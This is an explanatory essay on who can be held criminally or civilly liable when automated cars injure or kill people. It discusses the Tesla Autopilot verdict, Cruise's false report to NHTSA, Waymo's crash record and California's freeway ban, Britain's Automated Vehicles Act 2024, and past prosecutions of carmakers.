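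Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise and limits on punitive damages, argued against the $200 million in a brief supporting the company. The brief gives only Tesla's side, but it shows what is in dispute.

The brief mainly argues that the trial concerned strict liability, under which a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it was not careless. But Florida allows punitive damages only when there is clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which its courts have compared to the conduct needed for criminal manslaughter. The brief argues that Tesla's conduct was far less serious than that because Autopilot met industry standards, the company had worked to reduce misuse, and another person was mostly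 to blame.

The second of these arguments can also be used against Tesla. According to the brief, Tesla studied how drivers behaved with Autopilot on and kept adding warnings and safety features. This is evidence that the company cared about the risk, but also that it knew drivers were not paying attention. The important question is whether Tesla did enough once it knew. The argument that Tesla met industry standards is better, although it would be weaker if those standards did little to keep drivers' eyes on the road.

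McGee's behaviour is the strongest part of Tesla's case. According to the brief, he admitted looking down, reaching for his phone, speeding and disregarding traffic signals, even though Tesla had repeatedly warned that Autopilot did not replace an attentive driver. The jurors evidently took this into account when they assigned him two-thirds of the fault. It is harder to say whether a company can deserve $200 million in punitive damages for the other third.

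The brief also relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeal court ruled out punitive damages in another Autopilot case. A federal court applying Florida law normally gives such decisions a lot of weight, so *Banner* could be a serious problem for the families.

A narrower argument concerns the size of the punitive award. Florida usually caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. The award is almost five times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages but only about one and a half times the total, so whether it exceeds the cap may depend on which figure the judges use. The brief argues that the US Constitution allows a ratio of no more than one to one in this case.

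Business groups have also asked the court to throw out the whole verdict, arguing that it would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The Chamber listed the appeal as pending in summer 2026. If the judges removed only the punitive damages, Tesla would still owe about $43 million.

### Cruise's robotaxi and its false report

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. She survived.

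The driver who hit her first left the scene, and police do not appear to have announced an arrest. If no one was arrested, that would be a common outcome. Even in fatal hit-and-runs, federal records have information on fewer than half of the drivers who fled.

Cruise's own legal trouble came mostly from what it told regulators. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes what Cruise told NHTSA after the crash. The next morning, Cruise employees summarised the crash on a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but technical problems stopped that part from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that was supposed to cover what happened after the crash, but it also left out the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy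 of the full video the same day, but it never corrected the report and repeated the omission in another one ten days after the crash.

| Who acted | What Cruise faced | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement | False report |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million fine | Incomplete reports |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 fine | Alleged cover-up |
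| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Loss of its driverless permit | Unsafe cars and misrepresentation |

Cruise's fines total about $2.1 million, all for reporting failures. The Verge's *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024) gives the NHTSA fine, and Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* gives the smaller California one. The loss of its permit was the only penalty based partly on how the car had behaved. It was probably the most expensive one, since Cruise temporarily stopped all its operations.

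Prosecutors handled the criminal case through a deferred prosecution agreement. Cruise admitted the charge, paid the fine and promised to cooperate with investigators, set up a safety compliance programme and report to prosecutors every year. If it breaks the agreement within the three years, prosecutors can take the original charge to court. They said they offered these terms partly because Cruise had investigated itself, published the findings and parted with the employees it held responsible.

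Cruise was somewhat like a hit-and-run driver who was not to blame for the collision. Another driver caused the first impact, and Cruise committed the serious crime afterwards, by withholding information the law required it to give. But NHTSA had the video within a day, which made Cruise's omission less harmful than a driver's disappearance usually is, and also harder to understand.

The dragging would be difficult to judge by the standards used for human drivers. A driver who felt the car run over somebody would be expected to get out and look. One who drove on with the victim trapped underneath might well face a serious charge, because it would be hard to believe that the driver had not noticed. Cruise's car, however, did not detect the pedestrian trapped underneath it. Investigators looking for the human mistake would have to examine the work of the people who designed and tested the sensors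 long before the crash.

### Waymo's injury record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs far more driverless taxis than Cruise ever did and has published more about its crashes. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that they were involved in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance in those places.

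The company gives each result as a percentage and as a number of crashes avoided, which together let readers estimate how many crashes there were.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | About 1,030 | About 185 |
| Any airbag deployed | 82% | 357 | About 435 | About 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | About 58 | About 3 |

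These are Waymo's own estimates, but outsiders can check a good part of them. Companies must report their crashes to federal authorities, and the research behind the comparison, some of it done with the insurer Swiss Re, has been peer-reviewed (Quartz, 2026). Analysts have pointed out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. An earlier version of the comparison used human crash rates on ordinary streets, so the cars may not be as safe on freeways.

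The record also covers too few miles to show much about deaths. At the average American rate of about 11 deaths per billion vehicle miles, 270 million miles would result in about three deaths, so a fleet no safer than the average driver would have given prosecutors only a few cases to consider by now.

Waymo counts every crash its cars are in, whoever caused it, and human drivers caused many of them. In Denver in August 2026, a driver ran into the back of a Waymo that was giving way to a pedestrian, and police cited the driver for following too closely (Metzger, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, 2026). According to Waymo, a car in Los Angeles a month earlier critically injured a woman who was pushing a cart across the road, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit one of the company's cars (ABC7 San Francisco, *Woman critically injured in 2-car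 crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California*, 2026).

A pedestrian died in Dallas on 7 August 2026 after an SUV hit him and threw him into a Waymo, according to *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (Ardary, 2026). The Cruise crash began in much the same way. *Man dies after being hit by car* (CBS News, 2026) cites police as saying that the Waymo was in the opposite lane. A count of deaths "involving" driverless cars would include this man, although on the police account a human driver started the fatal sequence.

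The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of the most serious Waymo crashes in 2025, and its findings support the view that Waymo's cars are seldom to blame. The crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault happened when a front wheel came off a car in Austin, which had nothing to do with software. The passenger suffered a minor injury.

### The child in Santa Monica

The best-documented case of a Waymo injuring a pedestrian happened outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8.30 a.m. on 23 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot fine or charge anyone, described it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

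The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger and was empty. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road, passing between it and the SUV ahead. The Waymo was doing 17 miles per hour. It braked, but its front right hit her. She fell, then got up and walked to the kerb. Her injuries were minor, and she did not need an ambulance.

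The car stopped almost at once. A Waymo remote assistance worker in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road, where it stayed until the police arrived. A human driver has similar duties after hitting someone.

The speed limit where the Waymo hit the girl was 25 miles per hour. About 40 feet earlier it had been 15, and a car travelling at 17 miles per hour covers 40 feet in roughly a second and a half. The Waymo may therefore have been slightly over the limit just before the crash, depending on when it sped up. A careful driver might also have stayed below the speed limit while passing a queue of parents dropping off children. But the girl came out quickly from between two stationary vehicles, one of them a large SUV.

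The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the crash. NHTSA opened its own inquiry five days after the crash. If a parent driving at 17 miles per hour had caused the same minor injuries, even one federal investigation would have been very surprising. In New York City, injuring a pedestrian by failing to yield was the top charge in only 33 cases in 2023.

### California's freeway ban

The toughest action against Waymo so far came after incidents in which nobody was hurt. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280, and a video of the attempt spread widely online.

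California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" to the public because they had repeatedly driven into places where people were working, including in May, according to Long Beach Post's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo answered that the construction incidents had involved no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Safety problems had now halted Waymo's freeway rides in California twice that year, Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

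Waymo cannot carry passengers on freeways again until it shows that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complicated situations, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Until then, it can test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, and its taxis can still use ordinary streets.

The same department has been far more lenient with human drivers. CalMatters found nearly 200 Californians with misdemeanour convictions for vehicular manslaughter who had valid licences and no suspensions on their driving records. By contrast, Waymo lost its freeway access within a week of driving into roadworks.

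There are good reasons for part of the difference. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so if three of them make a mistake, many others are likely to repeat it until the company fixes it. A person who loses a licence can also lose a job, while a company that has to keep its robotaxis off freeways mostly loses some revenue. A regulator can also act to prevent a death without finding anyone guilty. But if the aim is to prevent deaths, it is hard to explain why drivers who have killed someone should so often keep their licences.

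### Compared with human drivers

| Case | Who was meant to be watching the road | Harm | Criminal result | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Safety driver | One death | Safety driver: three years' probation; prosecutors cleared Uber | Uber settled with the family |
| Riad, 2019 | Driver using driver assistance | Two deaths | Driver: two years' probation | Restitution of $23,000; lawsuits against Riad and Tesla |
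| *Benavides*, 2019 | Driver using driver assistance | One death, one serious injury | Civil case only | $243 million verdict against Tesla, under appeal |
| Cruise, 2023 | Nobody in the car | One serious injury | Cruise: $500,000 fine for a false report | Other fines of about $1.6 million; permit lost |
| Waymo, Santa Monica, 2026 | Nobody in the car | One minor injury | No known charge | Two federal investigations |

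Sober drivers who kill someone are rarely prosecuted. On Long Island, prosecutors brought only one case over about 116 deaths that did not lead to a charge involving drink, drugs or leaving the scene. Vasquez and Riad were prosecuted, but they had behaved worse than most of those drivers. Vasquez had been watching television, and Riad had gone through a red light at 74 miles per hour. People who did either in an ordinary car would also have been at much greater risk of a felony charge.

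Their sentences were light compared with those in England and Wales, where 93% of drivers sentenced for causing death by dangerous driving in 2020 went straight to prison. An English jury could easily have found Riad's driving dangerous. But English law is stricter in this area, so the gap may have little to do with Autopilot. A better test of Autopilot's effect would be to compare Riad's sentence with those of Californians who killed two people by running red lights at similar speeds while driving without driver assistance.

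The companies were treated more harshly than an ordinary driver in some ways and more leniently in others. No Uber employee besides Vasquez appears to have been charged over Herzberg's death. But a sober driver who kills somebody through carelessness usually avoids a serious charge too, and an insurer pays the damages under a policy that may be worth $50,000. Tesla faces a bill nearly 5,000 times as large for a crash that the jury found was mainly somebody else's fault. Regulators can also stop a company's whole fleet from driving, which has no real equivalent for a person.

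Five cases are far too few to calculate a rate. They are also the famous ones, and cases become famous partly because they are unusual. All five are American, so they don't show what prosecutors would do in China or Europe. None is a case in which a car with no human assigned to supervise it clearly caused a death. In the three fatal crashes, a human was supposed to be supervising the car but wasn't, and in the other two, the victim survived.

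## Who can be penalised when no human is driving

When a car with nobody at the wheel kills a pedestrian, prosecutors cannot charge the usual defendant, the driver. Suppose the car turning left across the crosswalk is a robotaxi whose software misclassifies the pedestrian as a shadow. A New York jury would have to examine the driver's awareness, and software has none. An English jury could compare the driving with that of a competent and careful driver, but it would still need a driver to convict.

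The people who made the mistake did so months before the death, when they designed the software, tested it, decided it was ready for that street or told regulators how safe it was. General homicide laws can cover such decisions. But prosecutors would have to show which decision led to the death, who was responsible for that decision, and that it was far worse than ordinary carelessness.

A company can't be penalised just because it knew its cars would eventually kill someone. A fleet five times as safe as the average American driver would still be expected to have about two deaths per billion miles, but that risk is hard to call unjustifiable when human drivers would probably have killed more people. Templeton sensibly argues that negligence generally means releasing software with a specific bug that the company knew about or should have known about. He does not consider it negligent to release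 software that must have dangerous bugs somewhere, because all complex software does.

### Passengers, owners, remote operators and engineers

A robotaxi passenger is the least plausible defendant, since the passenger chooses only the destination. The owner of a private car is a harder case. California's vehicle code treats the person in the driver's seat as the operator or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. Texas legislators made the owner of the automated driving system the operator under traffic law in 2017. Under either rule, the operator of a robotaxi is normally the company. But if a private car drives itself home from a bar, California's rule could make the drunk owner who engaged the system the operator. Templeton thinks this would be perverse once cars never need human help, because legislators should want drunk people to use such cars.

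Cars with Level 3 automation drive themselves but can signal a person to take over. The person may read a book until then. William Widen and Philip Koopman warned in JURIST that a manufacturer cannot settle criminal liability by putting this permission in an owner's manual, and that an American court could still convict a person who was reading. The time the person has to respond is also unclear. A European standard allows ten seconds, but no American state had adopted it when they wrote in 2023, and ten seconds may be too few if the signal comes when a crash is already unavoidable.

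Penalising remote workers is more realistic. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, explains that the state's new rules distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. A remote driver controls the car in real time, so prosecutors could reasonably treat them as an ordinary driver. A remote assistant only advises a car that is stuck or gives it a new task, and the car still does the driving. If an assistant wrongly says that a road is clear and the car then hits someone, a jury would have to decide how much of the mistake was the assistant's.

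Both kinds of worker need a driving licence, but it can be a foreign one, so the person at fault may be in another country. Remote drivers of heavy lorries can drive for at most 11 hours in a 14-hour shift. The rules set no limit for remote drivers of other vehicles, although California limits the hours of taxi drivers.

Writing faulty code doesn't by itself make an engineer a criminal, even if the car's records, which let programmers replay what the software did, make it easy to identify who wrote it. Others reviewed and tested the code, and a programming mistake is usually closer to a driver's brief lapse than to racing. The case for punishment would be stronger if the engineer had hidden a failed test.

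### Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*

Parliament dealt with these questions more fully in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* than any American legislature has. Ministers will authorise particular vehicles to drive themselves in particular places and conditions. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, will be responsible for how each vehicle drives. If nobody in the car can take over, a licensed operator will also have to oversee the journey.

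A person who could take control but is letting the car drive is the "user-in-charge". That person commits no offence because of how the car drives itself. The immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. It also doesn't cover someone who deliberately interferes with the car to make it drive itself where it shouldn't.

The user-in-charge still counts as the driver for other purposes, including sobriety. If the car kills somebody while a drunk person is in charge of it, prosecutors can charge that person with drink-driving, which carries up to six months in prison. But the immunity Parliament created protects them from a charge of causing death by careless driving when under the influence, which carries up to life. They therefore can't be imprisoned for the death because they were drinking, as many human drivers have been. This seems right if the car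 would have hit the victim even with a sober person in charge.

Ministers can penalise the company much more easily than prosecutors can convict a driver. Ministers need only be satisfied that the car committed a "traffic infraction", which is anything that would have been an offence if a person had been in control. They must assume that "nothing can be proved about the mental state" of that imaginary person. Running a red light would still count, and the engineers' state of mind would not matter.

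They can then order the company to prevent similar mistakes, make it compensate people who suffered loss, or fine it. Ministers still have to set the maximum fine, which they may base on the company's turnover. They can also suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation.

None of these measures is a criminal conviction. The table shows the main new crimes.

| Who could commit the offence | What they did | Maximum prison term |
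|---|---|---|
| User-in-charge | Used a car in an obviously dangerous state | 2 years; life if it causes a death |
| Anyone who uses a car, or causes or permits its use | Let it run with nobody able to control it and without an authorised system and licensed oversight | 2 years; life if it causes a death |
| Anyone, except in Scotland | Created a danger on the road that made an automated car break a traffic rule and kill or seriously injure someone | 14 years |
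| Company, and some individuals within it | Gave false safety information or withheld it | 5 years; 14 if death or serious injury follows |

The last offence is the most likely to worry a company that has permission to operate. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive, though it can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable precautions. The 14-year maximum applies only if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind caused the death or injury.

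A senior manager who consented to the offence or connived in it is guilty along with the company. Ministers can also require the company to nominate someone to be responsible for its safety information. That person is guilty unless they can prove they took all reasonable precautions, even if the company has its own defence. The nominee must agree to the role, but could still, like a safety driver, take the blame for a system that other people built. On the Act's wording, a manager or nominee who is guilty of the basic offence could apparently face the 14-year maximum too.

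Parliament has therefore attached the threat of prison mainly to dishonesty and unauthorised use. If a company tests its cars properly, tells ministers the truth and has authorisation, the Act contains no crime for a death caused by its software. Prosecutors would have to use older laws. They could charge an individual with gross negligence manslaughter. Under a 2007 law, they could charge a company with corporate manslaughter if the way its senior managers ran it was a substantial part of a gross breach of its duty of care. The penalty for the company is a fine.

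The Act also gives employees more protection if they admit a serious mistake than if they lie about it. Investigators can compel people to answer questions, but prosecutors cannot normally use those answers against the person who gave them, except in a case about lying or withholding information.

Most of this is not yet in force. The official online text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marks the offence of giving false safety information as "prospective". The international law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

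Ministers are still working out important details. In December 2025, the Department for Transport asked for evidence on sanctions and how to investigate incidents (*Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework*). The government then consulted on the safety principles for deciding which vehicles to authorise (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). Authorised vehicles are meant to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

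The part of the Act on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, except for its section on civil sanctions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. Rules against misleadingly marketing a car as self-driving take effect on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. If an automated car killed somebody in Britain before the main provisions took effect, prosecutors would have to rely on the ordinary law.

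### California's notices of noncompliance

California took a more modest approach. A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule has no driver to ticket, but since 1 July 2026 the officer has been able to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers. The company then has 72 hours to pass it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, or 24 if the officer thought somebody could have been hurt. The department can ask for video and for data on the car's speed, braking and steering.

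The police don't have to send the department a copy. As the California State Assembly briefing points out, it isn't clear how officers could check that a company had reported its own violation. The rules also set no penalty for the violation, whereas a human driver would pay a fine and could eventually lose their licence.

Koopman told ABC7 News (*Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*) that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that what happens after the notice is what matters. Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles*, another law firm's guide, says the notices will influence permit decisions. That could be a serious incentive, but the Assembly briefing found it unclear what the department would do with the notices.

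The department at least has better enforcement powers than it used to. Under its 2018 rules, it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, and it had done this to just two companies. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency vehicles in August 2023, the department had no lesser penalty available, so it negotiated with Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can now limit the number of cars and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. Keeping Waymo off the freeways in November was a restriction of this type.

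Companies must also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their vehicles are safe. This could help to prevent deaths. It could also help prosecutors after a death, because if the company's own tests contradicted its safety case, somebody would have to explain why it released the cars.

### The SELF DRIVE Act

Congress has passed no equivalent law. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would set national safety standards, override some state rules and let companies build cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). It passed a House subcommittee in February by 12 votes to 11. It was still before the full committee in May, according to Greenberg Traurig, and Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) still listed it as a proposal in late June. The less contentious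 Motor Vehicle Modernization Act cleared its committee by 48 votes to one, according to Congress Docket, a website that tracks bills.

The bill showed little sign of progress by the autumn. On 20 October, Aued (2026) wrote in *Tuesday's Headlines Do the Robot* that cities and states were filling the gap and that the federal government needed to act. If the bill doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

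Passing H.R. 7390 would not decide whom to punish. None of the six section headings in Bilirakis's (2026) *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* concerns liability. Greenberg Traurig says that the bill would create no new liability rules and would not protect companies from lawsuits merely because they had met federal standards.

### Ford, Toyota and General Motors

Prosecutors have charged carmakers over deaths before. In August 1978, a van hit a Ford Pinto from behind in northern Indiana. The Pinto's fuel tank burst and three teenagers died in the fire. Critics had been saying for a year that Ford knew the tank was vulnerable and had decided not to pay for a better design. A local prosecutor charged Ford with three counts of reckless homicide, and the judge accepted that a corporation could face that charge.

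The trial was narrower than its reputation. Because Indiana's law was new, jurors had to decide whether Ford had been reckless in failing to warn owners or repair their cars during the 41 days before the crash. Ford had already announced a recall. It also argued that the van was going so much faster than the Pinto that other small cars would have burned too. The judge excluded many of Ford's internal documents from evidence. The jury acquitted Ford in March 1980.

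A conviction in Indiana would have brought a maximum fine of $30,000. In a civil case over an earlier Pinto fire in California, the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million, still more than 100 times the maximum Indiana fine.

Prosecutors had more success when they accused companies of lying. In 2014 Toyota admitted misleading customers about cars that could accelerate out of control because the accelerator pedal stuck or a floor mat trapped it. The company had told the public that it had dealt with the root cause, knowing that it hadn't. In 2015 General Motors admitted concealing a faulty ignition switch from regulators. The switch could turn off the engine while the car was moving, which disabled the airbags. The company's compensation fund linked the switch to 124 deaths.

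| Company | Criminal charge | Result | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, 1980 | Reckless homicide | Acquitted | Nothing; maximum fine of $30,000 |
| Toyota, 2014 | Wire fraud | Deferred prosecution agreement | $1.2 billion |
| General Motors, 2015 | Wire fraud and concealing facts from regulators | Deferred prosecution agreement | $900 million |

Both agreements worked much like the one Cruise later signed. Prosecutors dropped the charges in both cases after about three years and charged no individual employees.

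These cases suggest that deception is far easier to prosecute than a dangerous design. Engineers disagree about how safe a fuel tank should be, and every design is a compromise. An email describing a fault, followed by a public statement denying it, is much easier to explain. Federal law also made deception easier to charge. It had no general crime of selling a car with a deadly defect, but after a scandal over Firestone tyres, Congress had made it a crime to mislead regulators about defects that have killed or seriously injured people. The maximum sentence is 15 years, close to the 14 that Parliament chose for its own offence.

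Three cases can't show how often carmakers escape punishment, and homicide charges against them are so rare that one acquittal proves little. Still, a driverless-car company that hid a known fault would be much more likely to be prosecuted than one that made an honest mistake with the same result.

### Making the manufacturer answer for the "computer driver"

Widen and Koopman think existing law leaves too much uncertain, and they want legislators to make manufacturers responsible. In other work they have proposed that courts treat the software as a "computer driver" that owes other people the same care as a human driver. Under that proposal, the manufacturer would be liable if the car failed to stop when a careful human driver would have stopped.

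The best argument for this rule is that it would save the victim's family from a long dispute about software. The family may need experts to examine the code and describe a better design to prove that a product was defective, whereas they need only show that a driver ran a red light to prove negligence. It seems unfair for a family to have a harder case because nobody was driving. The rule would also put the cost on the only party that can fix the software.

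Companies can object that this ignores how safe their cars are overall, since a system that prevents four deaths and causes one by making a strange mistake would still be negligent for the death it caused. But courts don't excuse a human driver for running someone over because they drove carefully for 20 years. Someone can support compensating the victim's family and still think the cars should stay on the road.

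The "computer driver" is mainly an idea about civil claims. In JURIST, Widen and Koopman raised a harder question but did not answer it. If the occupant had no duty to intervene, is the manufacturer a criminal when its car drives at a speed that would be a felony for a human driver, or runs a red light and kills someone? A company can act negligently through its employees, so charging one would not be absurd. But the software's driving alone wouldn't show that anybody at the company was grossly at fault.

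### Templeton's case for fixing rather than punishing

Templeton thinks that punishing a robot is meaningless. Fines and penalty points give human drivers a reason to drive better, and licence suspensions take those who don't off the road. These penalties do not deter software, but once engineers find a fault, they can correct it in every car. Courts cannot do the same with human drivers, because jailing one person who glanced away leaves millions of others just as likely to do so.

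He also thinks that software gives companies less reason to hide faults. General Motors would have had to replace a part in millions of cars to prevent a rare failure, whereas a software update costs almost nothing to send. This is a good point about repairs, but admitting a fault can also lead to lawsuits, bad publicity or the loss of a permit. Cruise left the dragging out of its report even though it had no parts to replace.

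Templeton's *An alternative to specific regulations for robocars* (Robohub, 2016) proposes making companies pay double damages when their systems cause crashes, instead of setting detailed safety rules. The multiplier would shrink over about a decade and then disappear. Punitive damages would remain separate.

He put the cost of human crashes at about six cents per mile. If r is an automated car's crash cost compared with a human driver's, doubling makes the company pay

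12r cents per mile

The company would pay the human rate of six cents only if its cars were twice as safe as human drivers (r = 0.5).

| Automated car's crash cost | Normal damages, per mile | Double damages, per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a human driver's | 6 cents | 12 cents |
| 40% lower | 3.6 cents | 7.2 cents |
| 50% lower | 3 cents | 6 cents |
| 80% lower | 1.2 cents | 2.4 cents |

The main problem appears in the second row, where a car with 40% lower crash costs would prevent a lot of injuries but, under this rule, would cost more to insure than a human driver. If that kept it off the road, people would die. Templeton also accepted that the rule would be hardest on small companies.

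The proposal is generous to bereaved families. A family that lost $2 million would receive $4 million, whereas it might receive $50,000 if a careless driver with New York's minimum insurance had caused the death.

Templeton's argument is weakest when a company knows about a fault and doesn't fix it, because an update prevents harm only if the company sends it. He recognises that punitive damages are appropriate in such cases.

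### Prison for executives

Others think that only the threat of prison will stop executives from ignoring known dangers, because they can't pass a prison sentence on to anyone else. A fine comes out of the shareholders' money, often years later, when the people who made the decision may have left with their bonuses. A company can also treat expected damages as a cost of business.

American food and drug law allows executives to be convicted personally for their companies' violations. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with rats in its Baltimore warehouse. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that Park meant to break the law, only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to do so. His sentence was a $250 fine. It is hard to see why the same standard shouldn't apply to an executive whose company's cars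 fail to detect children.

An offence limited to executives who knew of a specific, serious danger and did nothing would largely avoid Danaher's worry about jailing managers for things they knew nothing about. But it might encourage executives not to ask about dangers. Legislators could reduce that problem by requiring engineers to report serious faults to a named executive in writing.

Britain's Act does not go this far. A senior manager who helps to hide a fault from ministers can go to prison, but one who discloses the fault and keeps the cars running commits no offence under the same provisions. Ministers could stop the cars at once, which is probably more useful to other road users than a trial two years later. In the United States, the best-known long sentence for a car executive was also for deception. Oliver Schmidt, a Volkswagen manager, received seven years in 2017 for his part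 in cheating on diesel emissions tests.

### Comparing an unsafe release with drunk driving

A company that knowingly releases an unsafe car resembles a drunk driver in the most important way, because it makes its decision before the danger arises. Managers who read a report that their cars don't reliably detect pedestrians at night, and send the cars out that evening, could have chosen differently, and alcohol hadn't impaired their judgement. If the law condemns Robert Watson for driving to a bar, it should condemn them too.

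The company's decision can also do much more harm than a drunk driver's. Per mile, a system twice as dangerous as the average American driver would be only about a ninth as dangerous as a drunk driver, by Levitt's rough figure. But over 100 million miles it should be involved in about two deaths, one more than average drivers would be, while no individual drunk driver expects to kill anyone.

The comparison fails because "unsafe" is harder to define for software. A machine can measure a driver's BAC in a minute, but no similar number exists for software, which might drive better than people on freeways and worse near schools. Managers may honestly disagree about a test result. Britain's authorisation scheme will set a clearer limit, the closest equivalent to a BAC limit, by making it an offence to put a driverless car on the road without permission. The maximum sentence will be life imprisonment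 if the car kills someone. However, the offence won't cover a company that has permission and later discovers a fault.

Drunk driving doesn't benefit anyone much, while an imperfect automated car may replace worse drivers or help engineers build a safer car. That is a reason to allow some risk, but it doesn't excuse hiding the risk from regulators or people crossing the road.

### Comparing hidden evidence with a hit-and-run

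A company that hides evidence is more like a driver who flees, because both hope to avoid a penalty by keeping the facts from investigators. The same arithmetic applies to both. If an honest report would cost a company $50 million in lost business, and a false one has a 50% chance of going undetected, the penalty for lying must be at least $100 million to remove the advantage. Cruise's fines of about $2.1 million were far below that, although it also lost its permit.

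In some ways the company looks better than a hit-and-run driver. Its car will usually stop, and its staff can call an ambulance, so the victim isn't left alone in the road. A false report may also result from confusion between departments, whereas a driver who speeds away knowing that he has hit someone rarely does so out of confusion.

In other ways, a company that conceals a fault looks worse than a driver who flees a crash. The driver decides in seconds, often in a panic, while the company has days to decide and lawyers to advise it. Fleeing mainly harms the victim of that crash, but a concealed fault may remain in thousands of other cars, so the people most at risk are those who encounter these cars later.
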